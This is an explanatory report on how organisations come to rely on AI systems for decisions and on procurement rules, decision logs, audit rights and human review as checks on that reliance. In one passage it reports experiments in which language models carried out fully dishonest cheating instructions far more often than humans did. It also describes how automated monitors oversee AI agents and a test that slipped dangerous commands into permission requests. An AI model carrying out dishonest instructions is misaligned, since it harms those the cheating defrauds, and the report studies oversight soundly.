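# Procurement rules, decision logs and audit rights as checks on organisations' reliance on AI

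## What it means for an organisation to rely on an AI system

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan or a benefit, which job applicants to interview, and which invoices to check. In many of these settings, a member of staff still legally makes the decision and signs it, but their real share in it can shrink over the years. Lawmakers and managers have some older tools to monitor this: conditions on what an organisation buys, records of how it decides, and rights of inspection.

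Concern about organisations' reliance on software predates current AI. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described large public agencies in which discretion had passed from the officials who dealt with clients to system analysts and software designers. Software now does work that it could not do then, such as condensing a fifty-page interview or writing the reasons for a refusal.

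A provider is the company that develops or supplies an AI system, and a deployer is the organisation that uses one in its work. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the EU's AI Act, makes much the same distinction. Under it, one firm can be both, because a developer can put a system into service for its own use. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, so it can summarise, answer questions and draft. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts through other software, for instance by opening a case file, looking up a rule and sending a letter.

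### The steps of a decision

An organisation usually makes a decision in several steps. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. A designer can automate each function to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. These four functions are a little coarse for an office, where one person may draft a decision and another approve it, and they omit appeals. A finer division has seven steps.

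| Step | What it settles | What an AI system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Which facts reach the file | Search records and guidance, or question the applicant |
| Ranking it | Which facts or cases get attention | Score, sort or summarise |
| Framing options | Which outcomes anyone considers | Propose several outcomes, or only one |
| Drafting | The reasons and the wording | Write the decision letter |
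| Approving | Whether the draft takes effect | Pass routine cases, or flag doubtful drafts |
| Carrying out | What happens to the person | Start or stop a payment |
| Hearing appeals | Whether the decision stands | Summarise the hearing and draft a ruling |

Organisations can now rely on AI even to question people and gather evidence. In Utah's unemployment insurance programme, a conversational system collects facts from claimants and builds case summaries and timelines for adjudicators, according to the vendor Novatio Solutions' press release *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026).

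An early step in a decision can determine the outcome. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay and passes the figure to a bank, which then decides on the loan. The court noted that a low figure leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal. It held that calculating the figure can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, as the barristers' chambers Cloisters explained in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The agency had largely settled the matter by calculating the figure, even though the right to lend belonged to the bank.

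### Authority, control and reliance

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority from real authority, or effective control. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or sign a decision. Real authority is the practical ability to change what the organisation decides, by choosing the evidence, the options or the outcome. Shareholders have formal authority over a board but limited control of it, and top executives often rubber-stamp projects their divisions propose.

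Their model has a superior, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate, who proposes a project. (The paper calls the subordinate "the agent", meaning a person.) The superior can always overrule him, but has reason to do so only when she knows enough to choose for herself. She informs herself with probability E, and then picks what she prefers. Otherwise, if the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability e, she approves his proposal, because a guess of her own would probably be worse. Her expected payoff is

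E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is her gain from the choice she likes best, α (above 0 and at most 1) measures how far the subordinate's favourite choice serves her too, and g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The subordinate therefore has effective control in a share (1 − E)·e of cases. Suppose she studies one case in ten and he always knows his brief: nine decisions in ten are his, and all ten carry her authority. She has broken no rule. On the model's assumptions she is even behaving sensibly.

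The same arithmetic applies when a drafting system takes the subordinate's place, but one assumption looks doubtful. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed subordinate admits his ignorance and recommends doing nothing, which is a large part of why it makes sense for the superior to approve his proposals unread. A language model can produce a fluent draft whether or not it has the facts. Approving that draft unread is therefore riskier than approving the subordinate's proposal unread, and how much riskier depends on how often the system errs.

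An organisation relies on an AI system to the extent that it could not make its decisions as well, or at all, without the system's output.

Automation means that a machine does a task. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, distinguishes fully automatic decisions, such as a spam filter's, from partly automatic ones, such as a bank employee's decision on a loan after an AI system has assessed the customer's credit. The bank can rely on its system as heavily as if the decision were fully automatic, even though an employee still makes it. Full automation can also involve little reliance, as when a computer sends out every payment automatically but has no bearing on who qualifies.

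Delegation is an explicit grant of authority. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it transfers the formal right to decide, and the superior can no longer overrule the choice. Delegation is different from reliance. An office might delegate small claims to a system in writing and still be able to take them back next week, while an office that has delegated nothing might be unable to work when its system fails.

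Frequent use is the loosest of the three. Staff may run a spelling checker on every letter without it changing any decisions. An inspectorate may use a scoring tool only once a year, to choose which firms to visit, and that one use may determine its whole programme.

Legislators have started to write degrees of reliance into statute. California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from July 2027 from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. Where an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, according to the law firm Hunton's *California Expands Workplace AI Regulation*. These rules address the weight of an output in one decision, but not the other half of reliance, which is whether the organisation could run the process without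 the system. An employer could corroborate every output and still have nobody left who could do that.

### How widely organisations use AI

The best recent figures measure use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the yearly survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which questioned 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Among those whose organisations used it, 44 percent reported scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38 percent a year earlier. AI agents are spreading mainly in large firms. In organisations with revenues of $1 billion or more, 40 percent of respondents said they were scaling agents, up from 27 percent the year before, while the share in smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. Half of the respondents who used AI in their own jobs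 said it helped them make better decisions.

These are self-reports, many of them from top executives. Of the roughly 1,500 people who described their own experience with AI, 654 were top executives and 195 were individual contributors, the group most likely to include anyone who signs routine decisions. Public bodies are thinly covered, since only about 80 of the respondents whose organisations use AI were from the public and social sector.

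The survey's closest measure of reliance is a question about workflows. Nearly three-quarters of the "high performers", the 6 percent who credit AI with a significant effect and at least 5 percent of operating profit, said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with about a quarter of the rest. A redesigned workflow is harder to run without the system than an old one with a tool added, but these figures don't show whether the firms kept a fallback, meaning a tested way of doing the work without the system.

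### A benefits office buys three systems

A hypothetical benefits office decides claims for a disability allowance. A typical file is sixty pages long and contains the claim form, medical letters and interview notes. The law requires a caseworker to decide each claim, and the caseworker's name goes at the end of the decision letter. Over several years the office buys a search tool, then a summariser, then a system that drafts decisions.

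The search tool returns passages from the office's guidance when the caseworker types a question. She still reads the file, weighs the evidence and writes the decision. She has effective control, except that she may never apply a rule if the tool never returns it.

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, has tried a tool of this kind for asylum claims. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared 50 decision-makers who had an AI search assistant for country policy information with 30 who did not, and estimated that the assistant saved 37 minutes per case. The designers deliberately limited the tool so that staff would still need to open the full policy document.

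The summariser condenses each file to one page. Suppose page 41 of a file holds a doctor's letter saying that the claimant cannot stand for more than ten minutes, and the summary omits it. A caseworker who works from the summary refuses the claim in good faith and in her own words, unaware of the letter she would have found in the file. She still chooses the outcome, but whenever she doesn't open the file, the summary determines what evidence she sees.

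It is disputed whether anything like this happens in asylum work. The Home Office also piloted a summariser of interview transcripts, which saved 23 minutes per case, about a third of the reviewing time. The department concluded that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions or replace any stage of the process, and none of the users it interviewed felt that a summary had influenced them. In a parliamentary answer of April 2026, *Asylum*, the minister Alex Norris likewise said that decision-makers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and that it is only an aid.

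Three barristers took a different view in an opinion for the Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they stressed that both tools write new text for the official to consider, and so "funnel, filter and regurgitate" facts that the law requires the official to weigh.

The Home Office and the barristers are partly talking about different steps. The official still makes the decision, as the Home Office says, but the barristers are right that a summary can determine what the official sees. The pilot is less reassuring about the evidence stage than it seems. Specialists checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the comparison of decision quality covered only summaries that had passed. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript.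 Users' sense that they had not been influenced is weak evidence about omissions, because someone who reads only the summary cannot notice what it leaves out. *Saving time, risking lives*, an Open Rights Group article from January (Alsherif, 2026), reported that officials were already using the search tool and that the summariser was due for roll-out that month.

**The drafting system** reads the file, proposes granting or refusing the claim, and writes the letter with reasons. The caseworker may edit the letter before she signs it. The system now also frames the options and does the drafting. The caseworker's formal authority is unchanged, but the draft in effect determines the outcome unless she goes back to the file and works through the claim herself.

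Nevada has come close to this arrangement at the appeals step. In March 2026 its employment agency was preparing to have a Google system review the documents and evidence from unemployment appeal hearings and write a ruling, which the human referee must sign. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported officials' figures of five minutes for the system's ruling and 10 to 30 minutes for human review, compared with ten minutes to several hours for the same work without AI. The contract required the system to reach decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. In testing, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to draw on all the documents. The agency's director said these faults had been fixed.

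A system that only just met the contract's standard would get one ruling in ten wrong, and the referee would have to catch the error. The next safeguard is the district court, but a legal-aid lawyer pointed out in Engadget's 2024 article *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* that the court cannot substitute its judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. An error of fact that the referee misses may therefore stand.

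Saying that control "lies in the draft" is shorthand, because software has no stake in a claim. People chose the model, the instructions and the thresholds that produced the draft, and they may not work for the office. Zuiderveen Borgesius observed that an organisation often deploys a system for which others have already made many of the important choices. In the case of the doctor's letter, it is quite possible that nobody made the choice, since no designer decided that page 41 was unimportant and the caseworker did not know the page existed.

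### When each check applies

A procurement rule is a condition that an organisation must meet or impose when it acquires a system, so the rule applies before the organisation signs the contract. A decision log is the organisation's record, made as each decision happens, of what the system produced and what the person saw and decided. An audit right is an enforceable right to inspect or test a system, its records or how staff use it. The holder will mostly exercise this right after decisions have been issued.

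A procurement rule could have required the summariser to give page references, a log could show whether the caseworker opened page 41, and an auditor could compare a sample of summaries with the files. A bias audit of the model alone would not show whether she opened the file.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that audits and reporting requirements come too late in the decision cycle, and that public authority passes into a system's design at procurement. Audits and reporting do come after procurement, but the benefits office made three purchases, and nobody would have described the first two as handing over its decisions. How much caseworkers rely on a summary also depends on habits that form after the contract is awarded. Some systems are never purchased at all. In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32 percent of respondents said that their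 organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

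## How decisions pass from people to systems

In the benefits office, nobody ever decided to hand over the disability claims. The argument that effective control can move anyway has four premises:

1. Approving a draft costs a member of staff less than checking it.
2. Managers reset workloads and staffing to the faster pace.
3. The skills and procedures for working without the system decay.
4. Blame for a mistake falls on people who override the system and spares those who follow it.

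If approving a system's draft takes little effort and staff have high quotas, most drafts would take effect unchecked and the system's output would settle most cases, though staff would keep formal authority. Control would pass to the system without anyone having to intend it. Staff would find it hard to take control back once they had lost the skills to do the work themselves, and fear of blame would explain why individual reviewers don't resist.

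### Approving and checking

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compares AI systems in offices with the secretariats of imperial China. Emperors had the final say, but they could not read every report from the provinces, so the officials who handled the paperwork gained control of what the state did.

One way to gain power over decisions was to control the routing of information. After the An Lushan Rebellion of the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as fast messengers to their commanders, and the eunuchs came to choose which reports the emperor saw first. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, for example by showing him news of a famine only after he had approved a military campaign.

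Search tools built on language models route information in a similar way. Such a tool converts each document and the user's question into lists of numbers, measures how close each document's list is to the question's, and passes only the few closest documents to the model. The user can read those documents but normally has no list of the ones left out. Niu worries that a dissenting precedent may be too far from the question, by this measure, to appear.

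Writing the default draft was another source of control. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold executive power himself, but he could not keep up with the paperwork. Secretaries came to attach a slip of paper to each report with a proposed reply, which the emperor could approve in red ink or replace with his own. According to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever they proposed.

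Niu attributes this to the effort of verification. A reader can approve a draft in a moment, but rejecting it means going back to the sources, reworking the reasoning and writing a replacement. Checking it properly repeats much of the work that the organisation bought the tool to avoid. In the 2023 American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The brief was fluent and correctly formatted, and looking up each citation would have taken far more effort than accepting it. Products made for lawyers also produce such errors. Niu cites a 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues that found false or invented material at rates of roughly 17 to 33 percent across leading legal research tools.

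Checking doesn't always take much effort, though. A programmer can run tests on code she didn't write, and a caseworker can confirm a quotation in seconds if the summary gives the page. People also don't accept everything a machine produces. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, cites experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

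Approving a system's output nearly always takes less effort than checking it, but how much less depends on the task and on the tool's design. The difference is probably greatest when the output leaves something out, because a caseworker can find the omission only by reading the file.

### Faster work and higher quotas

An invented example shows how much depends on the quota. A caseworker has 480 minutes a day and handles 20 cases at 24 minutes each. Her office introduces drafted decisions and raises her quota to 80, an average of six minutes per case. Skimming a draft takes 3 minutes, and checking it fully against the file takes 15. If she fully checks x drafts and skims the others, then

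15x + 3(80 − x) ≤ 480

and x can be at most 20. She can check a quarter of her cases, and the other 60 claimants receive decisions that she has only skimmed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the probability that she is informed has fallen from 1 to ¼.

Other quotas give very different results for the same caseworker and the same software.

| Daily quota | Drafts she can fully check | Share of her cases |
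|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 100% |
| 40 | 30 | 75% |
| 60 | 25 | 42% |
| 80 | 20 | 25% |
| 120 | 10 | 8% |
| 160 | 0 | 0% |

At 32 cases a day, the office would check every draft in full and still decide 60 percent more claims than before. Whether the caseworker keeps effective control therefore depends on the daily caseload her manager sets, which the manager may regard as a staffing matter unrelated to who decides claims.

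In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect the higher quotas. They are writing about whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate steering weakens as well. When one system drifts away from serving people, it worsens the drift in the others, since economic power can buy political influence. Humans might eventually be unable to command resources or affect outcomes at all, which the paper describes as an existential catastrophe.

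For a single organisation, this argument is about competition. A firm that keeps strict human oversight of its AI systems will be slower and more expensive than a rival that gives it up, so it either follows the rival or loses business. Software is also easier to scale than staff, because training an expert takes years while another copy of a system needs only computing power. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers face taxes and rules on human labour that have few equivalents for AI.

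Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in this account pushes in the same direction. In it, people are onlookers who never organise or fight back, and the technology spreads at much the same pace everywhere. Jedlička considers this technologically deterministic and historically implausible. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike for rules on the use of AI. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so Jedlička expects it to spread at different speeds.

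Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, so the precedents show that resistance is likely, but not whether it works. The critique still weakens the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent, and it also applies to offices. A union agreement could cap the caseworker's quota at 32, and California's new law on automated dismissals already requires corroboration, which takes a reviewer's time.

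A benefits office can't lose claimants to a competitor, but budgets and queues can still push it to rely on AI. Nevada, for example, turned to its drafting system to clear a backlog of appeals. This evidence doesn't show how often managers raise quotas after introducing AI drafts. The Home Office measured the minutes saved per case, and a manager could use that time for checking.

### Skills and alternative procedures

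Skills can start to decline before a system arrives. Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people expect a machine to take over a task, firms and workers have less reason to invest in training for it, and the resulting skill shortage makes automation more necessary. Procedures can also lapse. Jedlička criticises the wider scenario but describes how sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others can lock an organisation into a technology that isn't superior.

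There is little direct evidence of decisions passing from people to systems. Hill cites a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, which found that those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. The survey cannot show that the tools reduced critical thinking, since people already less inclined to check things may have trusted the tools more.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier tools that replaced skills such as mental arithmetic, which few office workers miss. In their view, a calculator still needed someone who understood what to calculate, whereas AI systems increasingly do both the calculating and the work of deciding what to calculate. Their argument is strongest where checking a draft takes the same skill as writing one. A caseworker who has decided hundreds of claims by hand may notice that an AI summary of a back injury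 mentions no limit on standing, while a colleague who joined after the office introduced AI drafts may not expect to see one. It is plausible that relying on drafts leaves staff, particularly new staff, less able to check them, but this remains largely untested.

### Who gets the blame

In Niu's oldest case, the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer. Niu argues that modern offices also make disagreement risky, though the penalties are milder. An employee who overrides an AI system and turns out to be wrong bears full responsibility for ignoring an advanced tool, while one who follows it into the same mistake can point to the system's record or complexity.

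This argument is about incentives, which Niu doesn't measure. *Mata v. Avianca* counts against it, because the court punished the lawyer who followed the system. Niu also draws on Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person closest to a machine absorbs the blame for its failures. If staff expect to be blamed for following bad drafts, they have a reason to check the drafts they receive.

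Both patterns could exist at once, since a supervisor can see every override the day it happens, while a court sees a bad approval years later, if ever. The wider argument may not depend on blame. In the invented office, rejecting a draft and working the case by hand takes 24 minutes, enough time to skim eight others, so the caseworker would have a reason not to override even if nobody blamed her.

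Experiments on delegation and dishonesty bear only indirectly on how decisions pass from people to systems. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people instructed machines to do tasks with an incentive to cheat. In one task, participants had a machine report die rolls and instructed it in one of three ways, described in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. Some told it which number to report for each roll, some chose its training data from an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest earlier player, and some set a priority for it on a scale. Participants sought more cheating when they could get it through training data or a general goal than when they had to specify each number.

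In later experiments, participants gave instructions in ordinary language. They did not always ask for more cheating from machines than from human agents, but Köbis and colleagues found that the machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The language models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

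Nobody in these experiments risked blame for overriding a machine, so the results are not evidence for or against the fourth premise. They do suggest a separate drawback of handing work to software. A manager who wants fewer successful claims would have to tell a caseworker so, and the caseworker might refuse. The manager could instead give a drafting system the goal "control spending" without ever spelling out what it meant for claimants.

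### Niu's test across ten countries

Niu also tests one implication of the theory. If digitised administrations absorb their mistakes internally, fewer AI failures should become public as they digitise. The test uses 80 country-year observations from ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, which draws on media and investigative reports, lists any incident for that country and year. The main predictor is the country's score the year before on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates how far a government has put its services online.

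Comparing each country with itself over time, Niu estimates a coefficient of −1.004 (standard error 0.498). The index runs from 0 to 1, so a rise of 0.1 is associated with a probability of any recorded incident that is about ten percentage points lower. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. A conditional logit estimate is significant at the 5 percent level, but that method drops countries whose outcome never changed, leaving six countries and 48 observations. The usual standard errors tend to be too small with so few countries, and Niu treats the results as suggestive. The index does not predict the rate of incidents once any have come to light.

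The main problem is what the data measure, and a larger sample would not fix it. The index tracks online public services, not the use of AI in decisions. The database includes incidents at private companies, which no ministry could have absorbed. A year without an entry may mean that nothing serious went wrong or that nobody reported it. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish between the two, and points to Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as cases where harm built up quietly in highly digitised states. These cases show that failures can go unreported, but not how often this happens.

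The account of routing, drafts and verification is the more useful part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on this regression. Niu's remedies follow from that account. A system would record which documents its retrieval step left out and why, and staff would have to inspect evidence or give their reasons before approving a high-stakes draft. Private firms have little incentive to slow themselves down, so Niu expects such pauses to come mainly from public procurement standards and regulation.

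### AI developers that rely on their own models

Anthropic, which both provides and deploys AI, has published some of the most detailed figures on reliance. According to its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. The share is much lower elsewhere. Fortune (2026) cited a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29 percent of Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

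In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Quantity still matters for the premise about workloads, since somebody has to review the code, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

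Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer to read proposed code changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This improves on the previous process, but models from one family now both write and check the code, and they may share blind spots.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project. It took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed various models only the work up to that point, and had another Claude model judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better 64 percent of the time. In a second test, on 127 moments when the researcher's move had already been strong, the models' suggestions won only about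 20 percent of the time. Always taking the model's advice would therefore usually make a researcher's strong moves worse, and researchers can't be sure at the time whether they have gone off course and would benefit from it.

Three months later, Anthropic published an index of who does its research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. It means that the system can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

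Much of the monitoring is automatic too. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those (one in 2,000) reach a human. The staff who assign the tasks also supervise them, but Mint's account includes no figure for how closely.

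These are all Anthropic's own numbers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

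Other companies' figures have the same limits. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher by agent use worked with agents daily and used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

Even if accurate, the figures show how much work Claude does. Reliance also depends on how well Anthropic could manage without it, and there are only anecdotes about that. One employee told colleagues that about five months had passed since they last wrote any code themselves. Another described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that would also track whether human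 oversight keeps pace with automated research, which would come closer to measuring reliance.

### When handing over decisions is right

Handing decisions to a system can still be the right choice. If the system decides claims more accurately than caseworkers do, an office that insists on human judgement accepts more errors that harm claimants.

Suppose that in the invented office one draft in ten is wrong, a full check catches every error and a skim catches none. Eight of the day's 80 drafts are then wrong. If the caseworker fully checks 20 at random and skims the rest, she catches two errors on average, so six wrong decisions go out, or 7.5 percent. If she used to get 10 percent of cases wrong on her own, the new arrangement is more accurate and four times as fast, even though she controls only a quarter of the decisions. But if her error rate was 5 percent, the arrangement is less accurate,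 and the number of people who receive a wrong decision each day rises from one to six.

More human review would not necessarily help. Hill cites a 2024 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues of experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did no better than the better of the two alone, although results varied with the task. Where the system performs better than the reviewer, overriding it on instinct may well make decisions less accurate. In Hill's view, an executive's confidence or intuition does not by itself justify rejecting an accurate recommendation. It can also be rational for people to watch a reliable system less closely and turn their attention to something else.

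The four premises don't rebut this argument, because they describe how control moves, not whether decisions get worse. But the argument applies only where somebody has established that the system decides better, which is the main difference between justified and unexamined reliance. An office can justify its reliance if it has compared the system with the best alternative on its own cases, separately for each important type of claim, since a good average can hide bad results for a rare condition. A provider's test results on other people's cases are weaker evidence.

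The longer an office waits to compare an AI system's drafts with its staff's independent decisions, the harder the comparison becomes. Once staff follow nearly every draft, the file of past decisions contains mostly the system's output, so a high rate of agreement between the system and that file proves very little. The office would need staff to decide a sample of claims without seeing the drafts, while it still has staff who can decide claims unaided.

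Comparing accuracy cannot always show whether a person or a system should make a decision. An asylum official may never learn whether an applicant told the truth, so there is often no known answer against which to score either the official or the system. An organisation might still prefer the system because it is faster or more consistent, but applicants would have more reason to contest that argument than one based on accuracy.

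Hill describes a chain in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation. Even if each does a competent job, the assumptions and doubts in the original can drop out before the executive signs. Hill calls the result a "formation–authorisation gap", the difference between the grounds that a sound commitment needs and those that the signer can still see and challenge.

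An explainable model doesn't close this gap if its caveats never reach the executive. But she can have good grounds for relying on an opaque model if she has its validation results and knows its limits. Hill offers this as theory, without data, but an organisation can check its own paperwork to see whether this information reached the executive.

Reliance on a system can also stop being justified. An office may have good evidence for a system in March that no longer applies in June, because the provider has replaced the model or the legislature has changed the eligibility rules. The office can respond only if it has kept a fallback. In the invented office, deciding 80 claims a day by hand would take four caseworkers for every one who now works from drafts.

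## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

In the calculation for the invented benefits office, a full check catches every wrong draft and a skim catches none. Real reviewers catch some errors and miss others, and the value of their signature depends on how many they catch.

A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information she needs to judge the output, the time and skill to use it, and the power to decide otherwise. If any of these is missing, the review can become a formality. A caseworker who sees only a one-page summary lacks the information, however careful she is. If she has a quota of 80 drafts a day, she lacks the time to review most of them properly. If her manager queries every override, she may lack the power in practice, even though the decision is legally hers.

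### Why a reviewer accepts a wrong draft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a caseworker might notice that a doctor's letter contradicts the drafting system's recommendation to refuse a claim, but sign the refusal anyway because the system is usually right.

Suppose an AI summary of a benefit claim leaves out the claimant's limited ability to stand, and she loses her allowance because the reviewer doesn't open her file. His trust in the summary is reasonable, because his office has compared several hundred summaries with their files and found very few omissions. Relying on them also gives him more time for cases that the system handles badly. A new recruit who has only ever worked from the system's drafts might open the file but not realise that the limit on standing matters to the claim. She lacks a skill that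 longer-serving staff had and may also be losing.

The office's records would look the same in each case, because all of them end in an approved draft, but the remedies are different. A warning against trusting the system too much might help the caseworker who ignored the letter. It would waste the time of the colleague who had good grounds for his trust, and it wouldn't help the recruit who couldn't interpret what she read.

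### Approving an agent's actions

Some coding agents ask the user's permission before each action, which generates a lot of data on human approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents.

A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If three in every hundred requests are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of all requests, but so would someone who rejected three in every hundred at random. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

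In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the commands that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

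The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't report randomising the number of earlier requests. People who click through requests quickly might reach the fiftieth sooner, and might have missed the command at any point.

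Anthropic published these figures to argue for a product that replaces the approvals, so it had a commercial interest in showing that the approvals work badly. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no such interest, accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that constant requests for confirmation wear people out, though he asked for independent verification of a different safety claim in the announcement.

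The 39 percent figure for plans suggests that the same users can be demanding reviewers. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and users can compare them with what they wanted. But users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

An earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, from February 2026, suggests that oversight does not simply fade with habit. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5 percent for beginners.

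Experienced users may supervise AI better by watching where the work is heading and stepping in when it goes wrong than by approving every step. A beginner who approves every step judges each action in isolation, before it has had any effect, and has little reason to interrupt. If reviewers catch only one dangerous command in twenty after their fiftieth request, they lose little by giving up the later approvals and can use their attention elsewhere. This works only when the mistake is visible and the user can still undo it, which a caseworker can't do once a refusal letter has reached the claimant.

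The February study can't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while in 17 percent they interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run without interrupting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users setting up the product to suit their preferences.

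### Wrong advice in hiring and medicine

A programmer can at least see a dangerous command on the screen, but a recruiter who receives biased recommendations may find nothing wrong with any single one.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers had matched the other four for quality, so participants were mostly choosing which qualified candidate to leave out.

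*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose job candidates with or without AI recommendations. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. When a simulated AI system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. They did so whether the system's preferences matched common stereotypes or reversed them, so their own prejudices can't be the whole explanation. Some participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant still followed them under certain conditions. Kyra Wilson, who led the study, concluded that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious.

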